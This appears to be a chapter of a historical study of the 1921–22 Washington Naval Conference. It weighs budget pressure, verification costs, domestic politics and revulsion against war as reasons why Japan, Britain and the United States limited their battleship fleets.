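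By October the government was having trouble with the next budget. The New Zealand Times' *Japanese Finance* (1921) reported a draft of $800 million, or about 1,600 million yen, with 32 percent for the navy and 18 percent for the army. The government admitted that it doubted it could raise the money. This news comes from a single dispatch by a United Press correspondent, whom the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Budget* (1921) names as the source. But it is consistent with the previous year's finances, since the draft was about as large as the budget for 1921–22, and most of the surplus that had balanced that budget was already committed.

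### Takahashi's cuts

An assassin killed Hara on 4 November 1921, eight days before the Washington conference opened. Takahashi Korekiyo, finance minister since 1918, succeeded him as prime minister and kept the finance ministry. He had prepared the budgets that paid for the 8-8 fleet and now had to find savings.

Takahashi's savings came almost entirely from the armed forces. The preliminary budget for 1922–23 was 1,466 million yen, 118 million below the final budget for 1921–22. Spending on the army and navy fell by the same amount, from 765 million to 647 million. All other spending stayed at 819 million, so Takahashi protected the civil spending that his party had promised.

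The navy first asked for 479 million yen for 1922–23. According to the Dutch note, the government cut this by 85 million yen, to 394 million, in November 1921 without changing the 8-8 program. Japan had not yet agreed to give up any ships, and the treaty was still three months away, so the treaty cannot have been the formal reason for the cut. The government may have expected the conference to succeed, or it may have postponed payments because it was short of money.

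The navy's budget for 1922 still contained 102 million yen for capital ships. Koike Seiichi, in *ワシントン海軍軍縮会議前後の海軍部内状況*, a study of the navy around the time of the conference, traces what happened to this money after the treaty:

| | Million yen |
|---|---|
| Spent on capital ships, including ships under conversion | 44.0 |
| Moved to other types of ship | 34.8 |
| Left unspent | 21.5 |
| Carried into the next year | 3.5 |

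The total is slightly above 102 million because it includes 2 million carried over from 1921. In the first year the navy moved more of the battleship money to other ships than it returned to the treasury. Cruisers and destroyers each received about 14 million yen.

The shift continued in the navy's plans for cruisers. Before the treaty it had planned to build twelve for 80 million yen, but afterward it planned eleven for 171 million. It replaced most of the medium-sized ships with larger ones, including four of 10,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed. Each of these cost 22 million yen, more than a third of the price of a capital ship in the calculation above. The navy ordered four of the other large cruisers from the Kawasaki and Mitsubishi yards, partly replacing the battleship work those yards had lost.

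Kato had prepared for this before he left for Washington. He agreed that Hara, a civilian, could look after the Navy Ministry in his absence, a step that many officers distrusted. In return, Hara promised to support the naval budget after the conference. Koike thinks the bargain protected the navy from unlimited cuts. Hara died before he could keep his promise, but in March 1922, under Takahashi, the Diet approved the first of the new cruisers.

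Larger savings followed as battleship work ended. In July 1922 the Auckland Star's *Japanese Navy* (1922) described draft estimates about £7 million, or 70 million yen, below the current year's. The report gives extraordinary spending as both 300 million yen and £20 million, or about 200 million yen. The lower figure is probably right, because adding 117 million of ordinary spending makes 317 million, close to the 324 million left by cutting 70 million from 394 million. The navy planned to cut about 14,000 officers and men, reduce the Maizuru dockyard and close its depot at Port Arthur.

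By 1924–25 the navy accounted for about 15 percent of Japanese national spending, the British navy minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1925). This was half its share in 1921 and close to its share in 1914. Ono finds that the army and navy's combined share of the general budget fell from 49 percent in 1921 to 29 percent in 1925.

### Could Japan have finished the fleet?

Takei Daisuke, a naval paymaster who attended the conference, later wrote that the treaty had ended up saving Japan's finances. He knew the navy's accounts well, but his remark does not show whether Japan was unable to build the ships or could have built them at great expense.

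Japan had some room to borrow. Its national debt at the end of 1921 was about 3,500 million yen, roughly a quarter of a year's national product, while Britain owed more than a full year's. Ogawa calculated that armaments and debt charges made up about a third of Japanese state spending, compared with about 45 percent in the leading Western countries. A government determined to finish the fleet could have raised taxes again, sold more bonds or cut the railway program. But foreigners already held about half the debt, and the Siberian expedition was using up money that investors at home might have lent for ships.

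Ono doubts that Japan could have kept up with the United States. He accepts that the wartime boom made the fleet look possible, but points out that the American economy was nearly ten times as large. He argues that even if Japan had paid for and completed all sixteen ships, it would have fallen further behind the United States, which was building faster.

Koike similarly concludes that it was reasonable for the navy to accept limits while its ratio to the American navy was still tolerable and the government's finances had not yet broken down. The navy had won the money for the 8-8 fleet but expected its relative strength to fall sharply. Some officers on the naval staff hoped both to complete the 8-8 fleet and to keep 70 percent of American strength, although the second aim could have required many more than sixteen ships if the United States had gone on building.

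The budget figures suggest that Japan could have finished several more ships but probably not all sixteen by 1927. By November 1921 it had completed or started only six. It would have needed to begin the other ten within about three years, during a slump, with its surplus nearly gone and without the money for bases and fuel. Building more slowly would have reduced the yearly cost, but the first ships would have passed the age limit before the last were ready.

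The earthquake of September 1923 would have made completion even less likely. It destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in the fourth year of the plan, and the government had to pay for rebuilding. Sakamoto writes that selling government bonds then became extremely difficult. In 1925 the government had to close its Siberian war account with funds set aside for schools and rural development. Without the treaty, it would also have had to pay for several unfinished battleships in those years.

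## Why governments short of money wanted a treaty and not only cuts

A government that is short of money can stop building warships without consulting other governments. Britain's Cabinet banned new naval construction in August 1919, and in 1921 the US Congress cut the number of American sailors without any promise from other countries. Budget pressure is enough to explain these cuts, but it does not explain why three governments spent twelve weeks negotiating a treaty.

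Complaints about the cost of armaments had twice failed to produce a treaty. The Tsar called the Hague conference of 1899 partly because governments were spending hundreds of millions on arms, but the delegates agreed only that limits on military spending were "extremely desirable". A second conference, in 1907, repeated the resolution and noted that spending had risen in almost every country since the first. Hughes recounted both failures when he opened the Washington conference, in a speech the Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

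Each government hesitated to stop building warships because it feared that its rivals would continue. Patrick Kelley, the Michigan Republican who presented the naval bill to the House in 1921, wanted to finish the 1916 program and argue for disarmament once the country was prepared, according to the newspaper report *Favors Expanded Navy as Safeguard*. That September, The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921) repeated an unofficial report that Japan would drop two battle cruisers if Britain and the United States made similar cuts. Hughes told the conference that no naval power could be expected to make the sacrifices alone.

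### The condition for a mutual halt

Whether a government gains when it and its rival both stop building depends on four quantities:

- C, the money it saves
- D, the security it gains because the rival stops
- V, the security it loses by stopping
- M, the cost of checking that the rival has really stopped

The government gains if C + D is greater than V + M. All four must be in the same unit, so D and V stand for what the government would be willing to pay for that much security. If it stops alone, it saves C and loses V but does not get D, so it gains only if C is greater than V.

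Suppose that C is 38, D and V are both 50, and M is 1, all invented figures in, say, millions of pounds. If both sides stop building, the government gains 38 + 50 = 88 and loses 50 + 1 = 51, a net gain of 37. If it stops alone, it saves 38 and loses 50, a net loss of 12. The government would therefore keep building until its rival agreed to stop too, even though it would like to save the money.

When D and V are equal, they cancel out and the gain is C minus M. The gain would still be 37 if D and V were both 500, although stopping alone would then mean a loss of 462.

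A government short of money puts a higher value on the same saving, so C rises. This makes both a treaty and cutting alone more attractive. If C rose to 60 in the example, the government would gain 10 by stopping on its own and would not need to wait for a treaty. When D and V are equal, a government both needs a treaty and gains from one only if C lies between M and V.

In 1919 Britain had the largest fleet and ministers expected no great war for ten years, so going without new ships carried little risk, and they stopped building unilaterally. By July 1921 money was still short, but the American and Japanese programs had made it more dangerous to go without new ships, so the government approved four.

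Even when both governments would gain from a halt, each has a reason to cheat. The table shows one government's result in each case, using the same figures and setting the result to zero when both build.

| | Rival builds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Government builds | 0 | +50 |
| Government stops | −12 | +37 |

Whatever the rival does, the government does better by building. If the rival faces the same figures, both build and end up with nothing, whereas an agreement would have given each 37. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can still last if cheating is discovered quickly, because the other side will then resume building and the cheat will lose its advantage. Each government therefore needed a cheap and reliable way to see what the others were building.

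### Why checking cost so little

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. They treat spending on inspectors as negligible compared with spending on arms. For most weapons, the main drawback of monitoring is that inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping its word may also learn secrets that show where it is weak.

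In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In simplified notation, an agreement without inspectors can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The symbols mean:

- λ, the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ, the chance that the other state's own intelligence notices the work
- S, the total benefit that the agreement creates for the two states
- G, how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the other state caught and punished it
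- k, the cost of one period's work
- δ, a number just below 1 that gives future benefits slightly less weight

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. An agreement is easier to keep when the weapon takes a long time to make (small λ) and is hard to hide (large τ).

Capital ships met both requirements. Each took about three years to build, usually on an open slip. If foreign observers had only a 10 percent chance of noticing a new hull in any given month, the chance of hiding it for 36 months would be about 2 percent, compared with 90 percent for a weapon that took one month to make.

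Officials also thought battleships were hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1921 British assessment that the Admiralty would soon hear from one source or another if anyone started building a battleship. French officials doubted that a country could prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing. In 1932 a British Cabinet paper called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a large one would be obvious.

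Hughes's proposal also banned navies from making hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement ship before that ship was authorized. Without this rule, a government could have stockpiled parts and then built a ship much faster than its rivals expected.

Armies and air forces were harder to check than navies. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to military ones. Allied inspectors had successfully monitored Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, so inspection was possible. But Britain did not want inspectors on its territory. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. American officials worried that inspections would show the Japanese too much about the defenses of the Philippines. Inspection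 was therefore risky, and the great powers did not agree on any limits for these forces.

The treaty limited the number of battleships but not of cruisers, although cruisers were also easy to monitor because they were built over years in visible yards. Hughes had proposed a ceiling on cruisers and destroyers of 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 270,000 tons for Japan. The powers did not agree on cruiser totals until the London treaty of 1930, because Britain wanted many cruisers to patrol its empire, however few its rivals had. For Britain, V was therefore larger than D. The 1930 treaty allowed for the powers' different needs. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Britain's limit was higher for light cruisers, at 192,200 tons against 143,500 for the United States, and the American limit was higher for heavy cruisers, at 180,000 tons against 146,800.

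### Hughes's offer of 12 November 1921

At the first session in Washington, which most observers expected to be a formality, Hughes named the ships that each navy should scrap. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding had told him that the Americans would negotiate patiently at first but declare a naval race if the others refused. Harding also told Edwin Denby, the navy secretary, that the plan should be "sufficiently drastic" to prove his good faith at home and secure the support of Congress if any European power balked. Refusing was therefore risky, because it might have made Congress more willing to pay for the American ships.

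Hughes asked the three navies to give up the following ships:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Tonnage of new ships | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Older ships | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Tonnage of older ships | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |

Japan would also abandon the eight ships for which it had not yet gathered material. The Spectator (1921) gave the total as 66 ships, which matches the table without the four new British ships that had not yet been begun.

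### The money already spent and the money still to be spent

The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships. Hughes mentioned the sum to show how much his country was offering to sacrifice. But the government could not recover that money by stopping work, so C includes only the money still to be spent.

Hughes did not say how much it would cost to finish the ships, but it can be roughly estimated. If they were on average 60 percent complete and spending had kept pace with the work, finishing them would have cost another $220 million. If each ship would have cost $40 million in total, the limit later proposed for the two that became aircraft carriers, the remaining cost was $270 million. The higher figure is probably closer, because Hughes said that only some of the ships were at least 60 percent complete, and twelve of the fifteen were far from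 ready to launch.

The government also avoided the cost of running the ships, which would have needed about 14,000 sailors. In 1922 the House added $18 million to the naval bill to keep 19,000 more men, which came to about $950 a man. At that rate the crews would have cost about $13.5 million a year, before fuel, ammunition and repairs.

Sunk costs affected which ships governments were willing to give up. Scrapping a ship that was 80 percent finished saved only a fifth of its price, but the navy lost the whole ship. Japan's *Mutsu* was the extreme case. Hughes had put her on his list of ships to scrap, but the Japanese regarded her as complete and refused to give her up. Scrapping her would have saved almost no construction money and deprived Japan of one of its two most modern battleships.

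Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and to restore the balance the Americans finished two more battleships and Britain gained the right to build two. One of the American ships, the *West Virginia*, was 60 percent complete when Denby ordered work to continue, according to *Effect of Washington Treaty*, a cable of March 1922.

### A ratio close to existing strength

Hughes based the future size of each fleet on its strength in November 1921, including the work already done on unfinished ships. Each navy would therefore keep about the same strength relative to the other two. A government gave up its own new ships but no longer had to face its rivals' new ships, so its loss and its gain were roughly equal.

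A very different ratio would have made one country refuse. In the example above, suppose an unfavorable ratio raised V from 50 to 90 for one government. It would then compare 38 + 50 = 88 with 90 + 1 = 91 and keep building, even though it was short of money and could easily check what its rival was doing.

The security the United States stood to lose did not exactly match the security it stood to gain. It offered to give up 618,000 tons of new ships, while Britain and Japan together would give up 461,100 tons that they had ordered or begun. This suggests that the Americans were losing more security than they gained. But Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, shares Admiral Pratt's view that Congress would probably not have completed the 1916 program. If so, the United States was giving up ships it would not have had, and it lost less security than the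 tonnage suggests.

Andrade also argues that even if the United States had finished its program, Japan would probably have built enough to do better than the 5:3 ratio. Ono, by contrast, thinks Japan would have fallen further behind. Both outcomes were plausible in 1921, so each government could fear that it would do worse in a race than under the treaty, which made the ratio easier to accept. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Kato recognized that, in return for limits on Japan's navy, the American fleet would become smaller and less threatening.

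Japanese planners who wanted 70 percent of American strength still thought they were losing too much. The freeze on Pacific bases partly made up for this by making it harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan. The Americans also complained, about a British advantage of about one capital ship's tonnage. One senior officer calculated that Britain would have 558,950 tons of capital ships and the United States 525,850 after both navies finished their new ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*.

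### What the United States saved

In September 1921 the Navy Department asked for about $410 million for 1922–23, the same as it had received for the current year, according to the Evening Post's *United States Navy* (1921). After the treaty Congress considered much smaller amounts:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Navy Department's request, September 1921 | about $410 million |
| House committee's bill, spring 1922 | about $233 million |
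| Bill passed by the House, spring 1922 | $251 million |
| Bill passed by the Senate, June 1922 | $295 million |

The Senate's figure, from the Taranaki Daily News' *America's Navy* (1922), was 28 percent below the request. The two houses still had to settle the difference between their bills. Most of the Senate's additions did not reverse the House's cuts. According to the Congressional Record, about $20 million covered the cost of a new service pay law, passed after the House had voted. Another $10 million was for ships already being built, and about $6.5 million was for aircraft.

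Officials disagreed about how much of the saving came from the treaty. In February 1922 Denby told a House committee that the next year's naval budget would be $70 million lower, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Naval Holiday* (1922), an item on the conference. A month later the House subcommittee on naval appropriations put the total saving at $175 million or more but attributed only $9 million of it directly to the conference, the New Zealand Times reported in *Naval Reductions* (1922).

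Denby's figure is more plausible. The naval law of 1921 provided more than $90 million for new ships, while the Senate's bill of 1922 provided $10 million. This drop of at least $80 million accounts for about 70 percent of the difference between the Navy Department's request and the Senate bill. But the drop overstates the fall in actual spending, because the navy could also use $44.4 million left over from the year before.

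Kelley and Denby each had a reason to choose the figure he did. Kelley, who chaired the subcommittee, wanted much deeper cuts than the treaty required, and a low estimate of the treaty's savings gave Congress most of the credit for the cuts. Denby was trying to keep more sailors, and it helped him to show that the treaty had already saved a large sum.

The US Navy had 96,500 enlisted men in April 1922. Kelley's subcommittee wanted to cut them to 67,000, but the House settled on 86,000 and the Senate agreed. In the House debate, a member who opposed the deeper cut said that in February the navy could man only 13 of the 18 capital ships the treaty allowed it (Congressional Record, 1922). The treaty capped each fleet but let governments keep smaller ones. Because it also limited the British and Japanese battle fleets, Congress could make further cuts alone at less risk.

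Britain's final naval Estimates for 1922–23 were £16.3 million below the Admiralty's provisional figure, and £11.1 million of the difference came from stopping the four new ships. In Japan, the navy's share of the budget fell from about a third in 1921 to about 15 percent in 1924–25.

### How far spending moved to cruisers

Some of the money saved on battleships went into ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan moved about a third of its 1922 capital ship money to other vessels and planned to more than double its spending on cruisers. In Britain, supporters of a larger navy defeated the Cabinet's economizers in 1925 and won four 10,000-ton cruisers at £3 million each, according to *Economists Routed*, a newspaper article from that year.

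These cruisers were expensive but much cheaper than capital ships. The four British cruisers cost £12 million, compared with nearly £30 million for the four capital ships approved in 1921. Britain would have had to order ten such cruisers to spend as much as it would have on the capital ships. The ratio of prices was similar in Japan. Cruisers therefore reduced the saving in both countries but probably did not cancel it. A full comparison is difficult. In June 1924 the Admiralty told Parliament that it had no accurate figures for what all the treaty powers were spending on ships laid down since the conference (Hansard, 1924).

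The United States at first spent its remaining construction money on ships it had already begun, including ten scout cruisers, 42 submarines and the two aircraft carriers. In January 1923 Harding signed a naval act in which Congress suggested another conference, this time to limit submarines, aircraft and auxiliary ships, according to *The World's Navies*. Kelley, who was worried by the navy's request for new light cruisers, had come up with the idea. Two years earlier he had wanted to finish the battleships before discussing disarmament, but now he proposed an agreement before the new cruisers were begun.

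The conference did not take place until 1927, and it failed. In the meantime Congress was slow to fund new ships. Early in 1924 the House Appropriations Committee refused to start any, even of types the treaty left unrestricted, because it thought building them would set other nations a bad example, Time magazine reported. The committee's naval bill came to $271.9 million, $23 million less than the year before. Congress authorized eight large cruisers later that year but at first paid for only two. By early 1929 the Senate was debating fifteen more, and the House was considering a naval bill of $352 million, according to Time. This was 29 percent more than the committee's 1924 bill but below the $410 million Congress had voted in 1921.

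## Was it money or revulsion against war?

Governments were short of money, which made a halt in battleship building attractive, but they had other reasons to want one. The war had killed millions, and many survivors believed that the naval race between Britain and Germany had helped cause it. Historians have argued since 1922 about which motive mattered more.

### What historians have argued

The earliest explanation was that Britain was short of money. Raymond Buell wrote in 1922 that Britain's finances were "in a state of semianarchy" and that it could not afford another naval race. Harold and Margaret Sprout agreed in 1940, and added that a large British effort would have led the United States to build still more. In 1971 William Braisted wrote that Lloyd George lacked the "throbbing economy" Britain needed to compete.

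Gamble, who quotes all of these judgments, points out that Americans wrote much of the major work on the conference and concentrated on their own country. He accepts that money was short but thinks British ministers had also lost confidence in the battleship. Roger Dingman, in *Power in the Pacific* (1976), emphasized domestic politics and denied that the negotiators limited battleships because they thought them obsolete. In his account, Lloyd George used the conference to hold his coalition together while he dealt with Ireland. Gamble replies that a national coal strike, rising unemployment and a failing housing program were also threatening the coalition.

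Dingman explains American policy in a similar way. In a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he describes Harding as a president whom many considered a lightweight and whose party was still divided over the League of Nations. Borah had taken the lead on disarmament, and the conference gave Harding a chance to take it back.

Robert Kaufman (1990) and Emily Goldman (1993) focused more on the political conditions for an agreement. Ernest May, in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), lists Kaufman's book among studies that used the conference to warn against arms treaties that lack lasting public support. Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* reviews a dispute over whether governments can limit weapons without also settling the quarrels that make them want weapons. In Washington the powers did both, replacing the alliance between Britain and Japan and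 making an agreement about China as well as limiting their navies. These conditions help explain why a treaty was possible, but not why the governments wanted one.

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Main motive | Who should have led | When | What the powers should have limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | Japan or Britain | When budgets were tightest | The most expensive weapons |
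| Revulsion against war | The countries with the most dead | Soon after 1918 | Armies, or hated weapons such as gas and submarines |
| Domestic politics | Leaders under pressure from voters or rivals | When that pressure peaked | Whatever voters cared about most |
| Lost faith in the battleship | The navy or cabinet with the most doubts | After the war's naval lessons | Battleships, even without a treaty |

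The slump of 1920–21 and the largest peace campaigns came at the same time, so the timing does not settle the question. But it is evidence against the simplest versions of the first two explanations. In 1919 the war was a fresh memory and Britain's chancellor was warning of bankruptcy, yet Britain and the United States failed to agree on their fleets at the Paris peace conference that spring, and Lord Grey's mission to Washington failed in the autumn. By 1921 the United States had a new president and was in a slump, and women could vote in every state.

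### Could Britain have afforded a race?

Gamble tested the claim that Britain was too poor to compete and concluded that competition was "unwelcome rather than impossible". In November 1920 the Admiralty estimated that four new capital ships would keep the Royal Navy roughly equal to the American navy. They would have cost about £38 million, or a little under £13 million a year over three years of construction. The navy's Estimates were then £84 million and the whole budget was above £1,400 million, so the ships would have taken about 0.9 percent of government spending.

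His calculation leaves out running costs, but this matters little because running only four ships would have cost about £2 million a year.

A more serious problem is that four ships would not have been enough for long. Maurer's own chapter in the 1994 collection shows that British officials expected to build at least eight new ships, and perhaps twelve, even with an arms agreement. In February 1921 Churchill wanted about four a year for four or five years, although in August 1919 he had argued for stopping work on all major warships. Defending the empire in the Pacific would have cost even more. Admiral Jellicoe, whom the government sent around the world in 1919 to study the empire's naval needs, recommended a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships and estimated that it would cost £14 million a year to run.

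The table extends Gamble's calculation to these larger plans. It uses his price of £9.5 million a ship and compares each yearly cost with a budget of £1,400 million.

| Plan | Yearly cost | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Four ships over three years | £12.7 million | 0.9% |
| Twelve ships over seven years | £16.3 million | 1.2% |
| Four new ships begun every year | £38 million | 2.7% |
| Running a Pacific fleet | £14 million | 1.0% |

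The third row is three times the first because each ship took three years to build, so from the third year the yards would have been working on twelve ships at once. Falling prices would have reduced all these figures. By the summer of 1921, the likely cost of the four ships was nearer £30 million.

The budget of 1920–21 also makes the burden look too light, because it included about £350 million of debt charges, which the government could not cut, and some war costs that were about to end. By 1922–23 the ordinary supply services, which included the armed forces, cost £484 million. Four new ships a year would have taken 8 percent of that and used up nearly three-quarters of the £52 million the Cabinet saved by accepting the Geddes Committee's proposals.

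Even so, Britain could have paid. Lloyd George told friends that he "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas", and in July 1921 his Cabinet approved the four ships.

The largest omission from Gamble's calculation is the American response to new British ships, since Gamble treats the 1916 program as the end of American building. If Britain had built its four ships and Congress had then ordered four more, Britain would have spent £38 million and been as far behind as before. The Sprouts had made this point in 1940, and Maurer finds that the Admiralty itself projected that the United States would stay ahead in an all-out race. Gamble is therefore right that Britain could afford to build, but it could not afford to outbuild the United States. Even a British government with a balanced budget would have faced this problem, because the United States was richer.

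### Why the richest government made the boldest offer

The United States led the naval cuts, although it was under the least financial strain of the three countries. It was the richest, it was running a budget surplus, and its navy took the smallest share of national product. Japan's navy took the largest share, yet the Diet voted down a resolution for naval limits and passed the budget for the 8-8 fleet. Britain ordered new ships, while the United States proposed to scrap its own. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, the Americans gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the treaty, or 43 percent of the total, while the British gave up 591,000 and the Japanese 415,000.

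The same comparison weakens the idea that revulsion against war decided who led the naval cuts. France had lost about 1.4 million soldiers, more than any other power at the conference, but it refused to discuss limits on armies and asked for a battle fleet as large as Japan's. Britain had lost more than 700,000 men and the United States about 115,000. Japan had lost very few, so horror at its own losses can hardly explain why it accepted the treaty.

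Financial strain did have an effect in other ways. Britain had already tried to lead by example. It stopped building capital ships after the Armistice, and in November 1919 Grey advised from Washington that moderate British Estimates would encourage the Americans to follow, but they kept building. Because Britain had already stopped, it had little left to offer, while the United States had fifteen unfinished ships to bargain with.

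The Japanese navy was also ready to accept far deeper cuts than it was willing to propose. Before the conference, its leaders considered completing the 8-8 fleet, cutting it to eight battleships with six or four battle cruisers, or freezing all fleets at their existing size. They decided they could give up most of the program if Japan kept 70 percent of American strength. Prime Minister Takahashi later told the Diet that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

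The American government had a budget surplus, but it too had economic motives for disarming. Dingman notes that political leaders and economists in the 1920s expected cuts in government spending, especially on armaments, to bring prosperity. In the mid-1930s many came to believe the opposite, and governments built warships partly to revive their economies. According to a survey of the literature on the website Global Maritime History, Robert Van Meter argued in 1977 that the Americans also wanted disarmament because it would help Europe recover and buy more American goods. These motives could influence the government, but neither required it to give up so many ships.

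### Which weapons the treaty limited

The treaty restricted the size and guns of each cruiser, but it capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers, the most expensive warships. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an article by an American naval critic reprinted by Teaching American History, complained that the powers could still build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. It also argued that scrapping old ships had taken very little fighting strength from the navies. More than half of the tonnage to be destroyed was in ships that were nearly all too old, slow or weakly armed for a modern battle. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of fifteen of the seventeen existing American battleships due to be scrapped.

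The governments avoided the cost of the new ships and stopped paying crews for old ones that were no longer much use, as one would expect if they were trying to save money.

Revulsion at how the war had been fought would have led the powers to limit different forces and weapons. Most of the dead were soldiers, but a speech by the French premier, Aristide Briand, ended the discussion of armies. German submarines had drowned civilians, and Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but the other powers refused. In February 1922 the five governments signed a separate treaty that banned poison gas and restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. It did not limit how many submarines they could build, and it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

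However, many people worried more about arms races than about particular weapons, and the great race before 1914 had been in battleships. A treaty to prevent another such race would have looked much like the one the powers signed. Battleships were also the easiest weapons to check. The treaty's limits on battleships therefore fit the financial explanation but don't rule out fear of a new race.

### The peace campaigns of 1920 and 1921

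Harding at first resisted calls for a conference but gave way as public support grew. Campaigners had worked hard to build that support. The New York World, a daily newspaper, began pressing for disarmament in December 1920, the month of Borah's first resolution. The Women's Committee for World Disarmament, chaired by Emma Wold, formed in Washington the following March. It wanted an international conference and lower military spending, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records*.

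By the end of that month the committee had organized mass meetings in fifteen states, according to *Disarmament*, a press report of 30 March 1921 on Papers Past. Borah spoke at the Washington meeting, which asked Harding to call a conference. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, sent a telegram supporting disarmament "by agreement with other nations if possible, and by example if necessary". Few members of Congress would have supported disarming without an agreement.

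The American branch of an international church alliance announced a congress on reducing armaments in April, according to the Jane Addams Papers Project's archive entry *World Alliance for International Friendship Through the Churches, American Branch*. Late that month, petitions to the U.S. Congress included one for a smaller army and several from businesses that wanted lower taxes.

The campaigns grew in the months before the House accepted Borah's amendment, but Harding's change of mind also made it easier for Republicans to switch their votes. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* credits Borah with catching the public mood and says that Congress then forced Harding to act.

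The campaigners stayed active during the conference. The day before it opened, the National Council of Women thanked Harding for calling it and claimed to represent ten million organized women (*Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session*, 1921). That would have been about a third of the country's adult women, so the figure probably counts many women more than once because they belonged to several clubs. In December the social reformer Jane Addams led 500 women past the White House by torchlight (The Washington Herald, *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea*, 1921). Their meeting called for an end to chemical warfare.

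The best evidence for the strength of the revulsion against war comes from people who did not share it. The naval critic of 1922 wrote that the conference had met at the height of the reaction against armaments that usually follows a great war. He may have exaggerated this mood, because he blamed it for distracting attention from American weakness in the western Pacific, but he had no wish to flatter the peace movement.

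*The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*, in The National Interest, notes that many people on both sides of the Atlantic believed arms races had helped cause the war. Officials who had managed the last race feared another. In December 1920 Lloyd George told the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, that a race with the United States would bring "precisely the same tension" as the one with Germany. He thought the decision to enter one might be bigger than the decision of 1914. A month later Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office wrote to an American friend that supporters of a big American navy sounded like the circle around Admiral Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet. Both men probably meant what they said, since neither was speaking to voters.

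In Britain the peace movement put lasting pressure on governments more than it caused any particular decision. In another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, Brian McKercher describes a public and many politicians tired of war. Groups such as the League of Nations Union argued that countries acting together through the new League could each manage with fewer weapons. McKercher adds that cutting the armed forces gave ministers an easy way to pay for social programs without raising taxes. When the Commons debated the four ships in August 1921, though, much of the criticism was about their price.

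### Peace campaigners and the tax bill

Many campaigners used both arguments at once. At the Washington meeting in March 1921, Borah said that a "mad race" had brought Britain and Germany to war, and that he could see no relief for "overburdened Americans" if the new race continued. He claimed that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had spent $16.4 billion on their armed forces in 1920, more than in the fourteen years before the war combined. The figure must be far too high, because the entire budgets of the American and British governments came to only about $11 billion.

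Edward Rosa gave campaigners more reliable numbers. He was a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal government's measurement laboratory. In *Expenditures and Revenues of the Federal Government* (Rosa, 1921), he analyzed federal spending for each year from 1910 to 1920. He sorted it by purpose, so that a reader could see how much went to war and how much to everything else. In 1920 the government spent about $5.7 billion, as follows:

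- past wars, together with the army and navy: 92.8 percent
- the primary functions of government: 3.2 percent
- public works: 3 percent
- research, education and development: 1 percent

Spread over a population of about 110 million, the total came to roughly $50 a person, of which only 50 cents went to research, education and development. Rosa worked for a scientific agency, so he had reason to want that share to grow. His study appeared in May 1921, and he died in his office on the 17th of that month, according to Coblentz's *Biographical Memoir of Edward Bennett Rosa* (1934). A later article, *The Trend in Federal Expenditures*, called his work pioneering and noted that the government's Bureau of Efficiency had continued it.

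Harriet Connor Brown had already made a similar case to Congress on 11 January 1921, when she spoke to the House Committee on Military Affairs for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The transcript, *Statement of Mrs. Harriet Connor Brown* (Brown, 1921), describes a chart she called the "appropriation pie". It showed more than $4 billion of spending for the current year, about $40 a person or $200 for an average family. Past wars took 68 percent, the army and navy 20 percent and everything else 12 percent.

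Newspapers were calling for a federal budget bureau to reduce waste. Brown told the committee that such a bureau could save almost nothing from the largest part of the budget, which paid for pensions, the care of wounded soldiers and interest on the war debt. She called these "debts of honor" and did not want to cut them. Large savings could come only from the army and navy, and she wanted Congress to abolish that spending entirely. She also asked for a disarmament conference in Washington that spring. Anyone who wanted lower taxes therefore had a reason to support disarmament, even without sharing her horror of war.

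Yet Brown also wanted measures that saved little money. She singled out only one branch for abolition, the Chemical Warfare Service, because gas could kill civilians. When a congressman suggested that gas might make war more humane by disabling men for a day, she said she would get rid of such gas too.

Brown's figures also show that a battleship treaty could do little for taxpayers. Abolishing the army and navy would have saved about $800 million, or $40 for a family of five. After the treaty, annual American funding for new warships fell by about $80 million, which was 2 percent of the federal spending in her chart and less than $4 a family. The prospect of lower taxes brought people into the campaign, but most of the tax bill came from the First World War, and an arms treaty could not reduce that part.

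### Why the cuts went so deep

The three governments could have saved money with a much weaker treaty. Maurer argues that most officials expected an agreement to permit further building. The American navy's General Board insisted on finishing the 1916 program, and Beatty assumed that Harding could not stop ships already under construction. Such a treaty would have let Britain build its eight to twelve ships and Japan a reduced 8-8 fleet. Each government would have spent less than in an unlimited race, but far more than under Hughes's plan.

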